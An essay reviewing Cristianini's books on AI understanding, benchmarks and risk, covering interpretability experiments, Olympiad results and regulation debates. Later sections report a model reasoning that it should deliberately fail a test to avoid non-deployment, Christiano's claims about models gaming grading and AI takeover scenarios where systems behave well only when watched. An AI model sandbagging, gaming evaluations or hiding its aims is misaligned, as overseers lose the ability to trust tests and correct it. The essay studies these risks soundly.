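Donghi writes in *Verso un'etologia dell'IA* (2026) that the central chapters of *Forma mentis* describe experiments in which networks trained only on sequences form an internal map of what those sequences describe, such as a game board. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, using the game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The model received no rules and no picture of a board, yet only 0.01% of the moves it proposed were illegal.

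To find out how, the team trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with about a quarter when the network was untrained. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. Memorised games cannot account for this, because there are nearly two billion ways to play the first twelve moves alone.

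Othello has a small board and exact rules, and networks do not always build such a good map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map the team reconstructed from them contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of a good map, and researchers have to test for one directly.

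Donghi's review gives the most space to an experiment on general knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Single neurons in such a network take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute network from 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin".

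This was only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by intervening in that model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". In a passage that Donghi quotes, Cristianini concludes that Claude is performing a simple two-step inference rather than looking anything up in a table.

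He is right about the inference but wrong to exclude the table. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, consistent with the model having memorised the pairing, and the two routes operate side by side. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The experiment shows that a language model can reason through an unstated intermediate step, but not how often models do so.

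The same team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the multilingual parts of the process, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. The languages share most in the middle of the network. The first and last layers are tied to particular languages, and English remains the default for output.

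In an earlier Anthropic study, from 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had used only text to find it. When they amplified the feature, the model's output described the model as the bridge. Cristianini writes that such groups of neurons respond to a stimulus's meaning and not to its form. People assign these meanings afterwards from examples that activate a feature, and the labels are rough. But the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and a photograph of it have no surface pattern in common, so the network must have connected them at a more abstract level.

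*Forma mentis* opens with the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. About 11% of the human contestants reached that standard. The first problem introduced a new word, "sunny", for a line that is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. Contestants had to find how many sunny lines there could be among n different lines that together cover a triangle of grid points, those whose coordinates are positive whole numbers adding up to at most n + 1.

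With n = 3 there are six points. Three vertical lines cover them, and none is sunny. Only (3, 1) needs the third line, so replacing that line with a sunny one through the point gives one sunny line. Joining (1, 1) to (2, 2), (1, 2) to (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (2, 1) gives three. Exactly two sunny lines is impossible. For larger n, a solver has to notice that the non-sunny directions are those of the triangle's sides. The edge of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points, and any line other than a side meets at most two of them. So n such lines cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few when n is greater than 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side, and removing it leaves the same problem for n − 1, so the answer is always 0, 1 or 3.

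Cristianini stresses that the machines had to grasp what "sunny" meant and why it was useful for the proof. Because the problem was new, no stored solution existed. The definition uses only familiar terms, though, and the models may have adapted methods from older problems, as human contestants do. The Olympiad is strong evidence that the machines could solve such problems, but it doesn't show how they did so. Donghi reports Cristianini as saying that nobody knew how the machines had done it.

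### Are language models archives of text?

On 12 May 2026 the newspaper *la Repubblica* published an article by Cristianini about the book. Attardi (2026) shared it on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research institute in Turin, as "a different point of view". Giacomo Tesio replied that it was disinformation. He argued that language models are archives of text compressed with some loss, and that a prompt decompresses an approximation of whatever stored text lies near it. He described so-called hallucinations as decompressions that depart from the prompt and reproduce patterns frequent in the original texts. He considers this explanation complete and simpler than one that invokes intelligence. Another participant called Cristianini's position logical and prescient.

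Prediction and compression are closely related because better predictions make smaller files. A word to which a model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten for 1/1,000. The most compact way to store data is often to store whatever produced them. The rules of Othello take up far less room than 20 million games, and a network trained to predict the next move well ends up tracking the board. The compression view is therefore a reason to expect world models.

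Tesio's account fits the direct link from Dallas to Austin. He could also explain the Sacramento result by saying that the experimenters had altered an index entry. But getting from Dallas to Texas, and then combining Texas with "capital" to reach Austin, is inference, even in an archive. The Olympiad is still harder for him to explain, because no stored text contained the proof. If "decompression" includes writing a new proof, then calling the process decompression doesn't contradict anything Cristianini claims.

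### An ethology of machines

Cristianini's article began with two explanations of how a bat catches up to a thousand mosquitoes an hour in the dark. A biologist says the bat is only trying to get energy, but so is a mouse, and mice don't catch mosquitoes. An ethologist, who studies animal behaviour, gives a better explanation by describing the bat's sonar, its steerable wings, and a brain that turns echoes into movement. Cristianini thinks that people who say a language model "just predicts the next word" are giving the biologist's kind of explanation.

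In the thread *Re: Forma mentis* (2026), the philosopher Maria Chiara Pievatolo objected that the analogy fails because getting energy is a purpose, while predicting the next word is a mechanism. She is right about the analogy. But a phone keyboard also predicts the next word, and it cannot solve Olympiad problems as a language model can. Cristianini's point about the mouse was that an explanation that fits two systems equally well does not account for the difference between them.

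In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci similarly objects to treating language models as natural phenomena, arguing that they are complex but not mysterious because people built them and know the principle on which they work. This is true of the architecture and the training objective, but nobody designed the Texas features, and researchers had to discover them by experiment.

Cristianini proposes a machine ethology, the systematic study of how AI systems behave. He had already written in *Machina sapiens* that describing a language model as billions of virtual neurons is correct, just as describing a person as cells is, but that this will not explain why a person behaves differently from a horse. *Forma mentis* also cites the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that psychology is not applied biology. Donghi mentions research groups that already describe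 AI systems by personality traits and ask a model the same question while it plays different characters.

Such descriptions use words like "believes" and "wants", and Cristianini cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to justify them. Dennett's example was a chess computer. One could predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. People who adopt it attribute beliefs and desires to the computer to explain and predict what it does, without claiming that it really has them.

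Dennett's intentional stance suits an ethologist, but it cannot settle whether language models understand. Dennett was willing to apply it to a thermostat, and it would also work on Block's machine. The Othello and Dallas experiments support Cristianini's case better, because they show that particular internal states represent particular things and affect the answer. Cristianini uses Dennett to set aside the question of what is really inside a model, but then relies on evidence about its internal states.

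Machines also pose a difficulty that bats do not, because some behave differently when tested. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, which Cristianini calls an inner monologue. In a 2025 example from OpenAI, a model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on a chemistry test. It wrote in its reasoning that it had to fail on purpose to survive. The monologue revealed the behaviour in that case, but researchers cannot count on this. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

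Jack Lindsey, who leads work on interpretability at Anthropic, described a retreat from the ambition to decipher machines' thoughts in a statement of 3 December 2026. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The team's main aim used to be to explain a network's mechanisms in full by breaking them down into components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work that can produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

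The difficulty is partly technical. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that a network packs many circuits into the same limited space, so strong connections can link components that are never active together. A researcher who reads the connections like lines of a program will see functions that do not exist. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues more generally that there may be no explanation of an enormous model that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp.

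This supports Cristianini's view that science has to work at the right level, and Lindsey also writes of studying model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". But it does not support replacing the study of internal activity with observation of behaviour. Anthropic's team wants to read internal activity more than before because outputs and written reasoning are becoming less reliable guides. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of the team's tools, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The results are partial, though even a partial reading can show that Texas was involved. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

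### What "not like us" means now

In 2023 Cristianini described machine intelligence as knowing what to do without knowing why, so machines differed from people in what they lacked. In the *Repubblica* article he called today's systems "an alien and primitive" kind of mind, and *Forma mentis* concludes that they are neither parrots nor persons. In his account, machines now have ideas and intermediate steps of reasoning, but these take a different form from ours. He still says that machines do not think like us, but he has moved from denying that they think to claiming that they think differently.

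Some of the older reasons for the slogan no longer hold. Fontanin argues that children can learn a new noun at first hearing while machines need many repetitions, and that machines produce one word at a time instead of thinking in sentences. She hopes that knowing this will discourage readers from humanising chatbots. Her first contrast is fair for training, but a trained model can use a new word after a single definition, as "sunny" showed. On the second, Lindsey and colleagues found that although Claude outputs one word at a time, it often plans a rhyme before it begins the line. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending with that word in 70% of cases.

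The best evidence of an alien form comes from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the same model runs two processes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found another case in the Othello network, which records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas a human observer would record them as black or white.

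However, most people would also take the route through Texas. The evidence so far suggests that whether a machine thinks like us depends on the task. It is also odd to call systems "primitive" when they match the best young mathematicians.

A contributor to the Nexa thread who signs as karlessi argues in *Re: Forma mentis* that machines have no thoughts and that researchers who talk of neurons that recognise concepts should coin new terms. Cristianini answers that denying machines any cognitive ability is as much a mistake as crediting them with human abilities. The criticism does apply to some of his wording, since he calls Anthropic's features "ideas", a word that usually implies somebody who has them.

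Cristianini has relied throughout on consciousness as the difference between human and machine understanding. In 2024 he said without qualification that the machines' understanding lacks it. *Forma mentis* calls consciousness another dimension, "perhaps" unreachable, and describes Claude as almost certainly not conscious, in Donghi's account. None of the experiments addresses whether machines are conscious. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the opacity of AI systems also makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient.

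## Superhuman machines, risk and control, 2023 to 2026

Cristianini asked in *Sovrumano* (2025; *Superhuman* in English) how far machines' abilities could go, a year before he wrote about the inside of language models in *Forma mentis*. The book's three parts describe three stages. Artificial narrow intelligence beats people at single tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match them at every cognitive task people perform. Artificial superintelligence would also solve problems that people cannot grasp. He told Feltri (2025), in *Where Artificial Intelligence Has Already Surpassed Us*, that by "superhuman" he simply means a machine with greater capabilities than his own.

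### Machines that beat people at one task

In the review *La superintelligenza artificiale*, Donghi (2025) sums up the book's recurring pattern as overtaking, disbelief and growing distance. A machine surpasses the best people, they can hardly believe it, and soon the contest is no longer close. After his third defeat by AlphaGo in 2016, Lee Sedol apologised for being so weak.

The book's first long example is image recognition. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs trained on 1.2 million photographs and then sorted 100,000 new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five guesses.

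| Year | Who labelled the photographs | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Best program | 74.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 83.6% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 93.3% |
| 2014 | Andrej Karpathy, on 1,500 photographs | 94.9% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 96.4% |
| 2017 | SENet | 97.7% |

Most of the figures in Donghi's review, which gives 97.5% for SENet, match those in the original papers. The 83.6% for AlexNet is for the version trained only on the contest's own photographs, and a version with extra training data reached 84.7%. AlexNet's first guess was right only about 62% of the time.

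The human score is less reliable than the machine scores because it comes from one person. Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images before he started, and many of his mistakes involved fine distinctions such as dog breeds. A second volunteer, who practised less, got 12% of 258 images wrong. Karpathy's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone gives it a range of about 1.1 percentage points either way. In February 2015 a Microsoft team announced that it had surpassed human performance with an error of 4.94%, which is well within that range. Ten months later, ResNet's error of 3.6% was below that range.

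Even then, programs had not fully overtaken people. In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared programs with five trained people, using corrected labels. Only the newest programs equalled the best of the five, and people were still about four percentage points ahead on everyday objects, excluding animals. Only the programs did worse on newly collected photographs.

Go fits the pattern better, but it too has an exception, which shows that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. Feltri writes that a human could not possibly beat today's programs, but in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest. Using a trick that another program had found, he slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones, and it failed to detect the danger.

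Two of the book's other examples come from science. One is an AI system that read mammograms. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, it cut missed cancers by 9.4 percentage points in American data and by 2.7 in British data, compared with the original readings. The other is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Donghi credits it with 80 points out of 100 in the field's contest in 2018, but its median score on the hardest proteins that year was 58.9. The large improvement came in 2020, when its successor reached a median of 92.4 over all proteins. No person could do this task by eye, so AlphaFold overtook other programs rather than human experts.

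### From one task to all of them

Researchers need tests to know when a machine has caught up with people in general. Cristianini describes a "machine psychometrics" in which evaluators write ever harder exams and developers train machines to pass them. The results are objective, repeatable measurements, as he told Feltri, but someone still has to choose whom to compare the machine with. A model that programs better than the average person may do worse than most programmers.

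Companies were following two routes to AGI when the book appeared. One is the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of existing models will become generally intelligent. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls steadily with the computing power used in training, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error L by about 11%. The formula predicts how well a model guesses words, but not which abilities it gains as a result. The other route is to have the model reason step by step before it answers. On a 15-question qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.8 correct answers in 2024, and its reasoning model o1 averaged 11.1. Cristianini thought the two routes might work together, and considered this a question of engineering, not opinion.

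He also describes how people who doubt that any of this is possible concede each new success and then add "yes, but". Alan Turing listed such objections in 1950, including that machines would never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Researchers have since turned some of these into tests, and machines have passed several. Cristianini finds it strange that people spend billions on building a thinking machine while refusing to accept that one is possible.

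Some of this resistance is reasonable. People who said "yes, but" about ImageNet in 2015 were right that the test left out something important, as Shankar's experiment showed. The objection becomes an evasion when nobody will say in advance which test would settle it. Cristianini asks doubters to name that test. He calls what machines will never be able to do "the residue", and wants people to identify it now because he expects their jobs and identity to depend on it.

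*Sovrumano* ends with an attempt to write the last such test. In late 2024 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI invited experts everywhere to send in the hardest questions they could think of. They rejected any that were easy or had answers online, and called the result Humanity's Last Exam. The finished version has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects.

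When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set, by o1. GPT-5 had reached 25.3% by the time *Nature* published the exam in January 2026, according to Scimex's *AIs fail 'Humanity's Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

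That model could use tools, so its score is not strictly comparable with o1's. The first scores were also low because the organisers had kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. But neither fact explains most of the rise, and Cristianini's expectation that machines would soon pass even this exam has largely come true. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the remaining gap. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology.

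The University of Sydney article objects that benchmarks measure performance on tasks, not intelligence. A student who passes a bar exam can usually do other things that lawyers do, because these abilities go together in people, but they may not in machines. Cristianini would answer that intelligence, in his sense, is just effective behaviour. But his definition also requires success in new situations, and an exam tests this only if its questions differ enough from what the model has learned.

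### Problems that people cannot grasp

Humanity's Last Exam cannot test for the book's third stage. The people who wrote its questions knew the answers, so a perfect score would show that a machine matched the best human experts in every subject, but not that it understood anything they did not.

Cristianini begins his argument for the third stage by claiming that every intelligence has limits. His cat does not understand quantum mechanics, but she hears the postman coming before he does and sees mice at the bottom of the garden. People have limits too, so some problems must be beyond them. Machines have different limits, and can already detect wi-fi networks and wavelengths invisible to us. He told Feltri that the machine will go further until it "enters a world incomprehensible to us".

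The existence of problems that people cannot solve does not show that machines will solve them. Some problems may be beyond both. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A machine's limits could also differ from ours without surpassing ours in any way that matters.

The cat's hearing is also a poor analogy for understanding. People cannot hear ultrasound, but they can detect it with a microphone and learn how bats use it, whereas a cat could not understand quantum mechanics with any instrument. To support his conclusion, Cristianini needs a case in which a machine has a concept that people do not grasp even with help.

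Image recognition provides some evidence of this kind. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a dog for a cat. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed every photograph in a collection this way and labelled each with the program's mistaken answer. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new program trained on this collection classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about dogs and cats that programs can use.

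A chess study suggests that people can learn some ideas that machines find first. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, that did not appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters example positions with the program's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

A famous mathematical result of October 2026 concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about a colouring puzzle. Each point in a network gets one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The conjecture says that the puzzle becomes intractable once a few rules have to be broken. Specifically, it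 says that with enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as a huge class of problems that probably have no fast solution) to distinguish networks where 99% of the rules can hold together from networks where at most 1% can.

OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). By this standard, machines can now do the "something really new" on Turing's list. In March 2025 Cristianini had placed the field at "agents", the third of five levels that OpenAI uses to describe progress. This proof meets the description of the fourth level, "innovators".

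People had not found this proof before, but they can understand it. A person posed the question, and a specialist could recognise what was new in the answer. A machine would come closer to Cristianini's third stage if it produced a proof that Lean accepted but no mathematician could follow. People would then know that a theorem was true without understanding why. Even then, they might be limited only by time and memory, since a person with enough paper can check any single step.

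In the interview *La scorciatoia*, Cristianini told Schiaffonati (2023) that no intelligence can work on all problems and in all environments. A 1997 result by David Wolpert and William Macready supports him, since it shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This limit offers little reassurance, because a machine could fail at countless problems that nobody will ever meet and still be better than people at all the ones they care about.

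### Regulating, not unplugging

Cristianini wrote about how to live with machines that surpass us well before *Sovrumano*. He took up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's worry about such machines, which Wiener compared to the talisman in a horror story that grants wishes literally. In a passage of *The Shortcut* that Bonasera quotes in *Macchine e noi* (2025), Cristianini writes that the damage has been limited so far, but asks how people can keep machines from breaking basic social norms while following human instructions.

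The last chapter of *The Shortcut* (2023) is titled "Regulating, not Unplugging". Cristianini explained the phrase to Schiaffonati that December. He said that going back is impossible because society has dismantled some of the older infrastructure and competitors would not give up the technology. He also thought it would be irresponsible, given the benefits in medicine, education and free translation. He wanted governments to regulate instead, and said licences and inspections are "not a taboo".

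On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Cristianini answered in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, an article for The Conversation. He respected the signatories and favoured reducing any risk, but complained that they gave no tangible scenario. Of the dangers listed on the center's website, he thought only weaponisation could plausibly lead to extinction, and that those who made the claim should explain how the others could.

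Cristianini took a middle position among the British academics whose comments the Science Media Centre collected in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. The roboticist Noel Sharkey denied that there was any existential threat or any evidence for one. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of computing, thought it prudent to assume a threat unless somebody could prove it impossible, and he described a scenario in which a superintelligence designs a succession of deadly viruses. Cristianini ruled out unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination as causes of extinction, but said he could imagine some abstract scenarios in which AI could cause it.

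He was right that a warning without a mechanism gives governments little to act on. But he treated the earlier petition of March 2023 unfairly. He told the Science Media Centre that it listed forms of discrimination and injustice, although his own article quotes its question about nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". He also described it as a request to pause deployment, when it had asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. His case against unplugging therefore only partly answers the petition. His point about competitors still applies, but society does not depend on systems that nobody has built.

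By January 2024 he was "very optimistic", he told Anthony (2024) in *Meet the Academic*. He said that laws were on their way and that people were acting before they had ruined things, which they had failed to do with the environment. His main technical worry in that interview was machines that choose their own intermediate goals. A language model that breaks a problem into steps has many more opportunities than a recommender to choose a step that violates people's values.

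That August he was more guarded. He told Capocci (2024), in *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, that people would need a few more years to learn to control the technology and should be prudent until then. In the Feltri interview of March 2025 he gave more attention to work, naming translators as the first to suffer and radiologists, drivers, journalists, teachers and doctors as possibly next. He also said that machines may one day collect their own data through robots and cars, so that people could no longer see everything the machines learn. He said the mission for researchers that year was to work out how to measure, control and contain a machine more intelligent than people.

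Cristianini warns most often about a machine that achieves the goal it was given by means people would reject. Job loss is his second most frequent concern, at least since 2025. He gives no probability or date for a catastrophe in any of these statements. The "few more years" he mentioned in 2024 are his estimate of how long people need to learn to control such machines.

Cristianini's advice about timing is not entirely consistent. In 2023 he told AIhub that the facts should come before regulation, but a year later he praised lawmakers for acting before the damage was done. Licensing could reconcile the two positions, because a company would have to produce the facts before it released a system. The European Union has gone some way in this direction. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The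 accompanying voluntary code lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These are much closer to the specifics about danger that he asked for in 2023.

Inspections also depend on whether inspectors can understand what they find. Cristianini told Schiaffonati that people want machines to take over the effort of understanding, but still want to understand enough to check them. He thought the easiest course would be to accept what machines do, though this would bring some anxiety and some loss of autonomy. He insists that machines should adapt to people, rather than the reverse.

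### A takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Cristianini's video recommender has the same fault, with clicks as its score. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* had also described two scenarios of the kind that Cristianini found missing in 2023. In one, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets such as profit or reported crime, until people can no longer correct the course. In the other, training favours systems that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. They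 behave well while people are watching, but during a crisis such as a war many fail at once, and people cannot regain control.

The best reply to Christiano is that cheating on a test is not yet evidence that a system has all the abilities it would need to seize power. It would have to keep the same aim across many situations, hide that aim from its overseers and gain resources that people could not take back. A three-year forecast depends on the remaining abilities arriving quickly and together. Researchers can test for each ability separately, as Cristianini's machine psychometrics would suggest.

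Such tests only work if machines do their best on them. The OpenAI model that planned to fail a chemistry test shows that they might not, and a system capable of a takeover would have more reason to hide its abilities. If Christiano is even roughly right about the timing, the danger would arrive during the few years Cristianini gives for learning control. Prudence would then require limits on building more capable systems as well as rules for using them.

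### Who chooses the goals

The historian of political thought Jacopo Bonasera has a different objection to Cristianini. He thinks constantly comparing human and machine abilities pushes politics into the background. He points to phrases such as "the final challenge" and "beating us at our own game", which present the history of AI as a race past one barrier after another. In such a story, political problems arise only when a machine becomes too hard to understand. Bonasera wants to know how algorithms change working conditions and who directs the money for research.

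Cristianini asks how to stop machines from violating norms. Bonasera replies that machines mostly confirm them, because they learn from data that an unequal society has produced and then present the results as natural. He also compares Cristianini's social machines to the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of the market as a spontaneous order that nobody controls.

The comparison with Hayek is only partly right. Hayek used the idea to argue that governments should not try to steer the market, whereas Cristianini argues for regulation on the grounds that platforms escape their operators' control. He also does not ignore power altogether. His work on government scoring was almost entirely about it, and he reminded Feltri that the steam engine moved workers into cities, created a proletariat and led to revolutions. The problem of control would also remain under different owners, since a public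 broadcaster's recommender could learn to exploit teenagers as a private one does.

Bonasera's criticism is stronger against *Sovrumano* than against the earlier work. Cristianini asks how people will control a superhuman machine, but those people belong to groups with different interests. A translator who has lost her income and the company whose software replaced her may both want the machine to remain under control, but they will disagree about what it should do. Regulators can use licences and inspections to check whether a machine pursues its goal safely, but not to settle who sets that goal.
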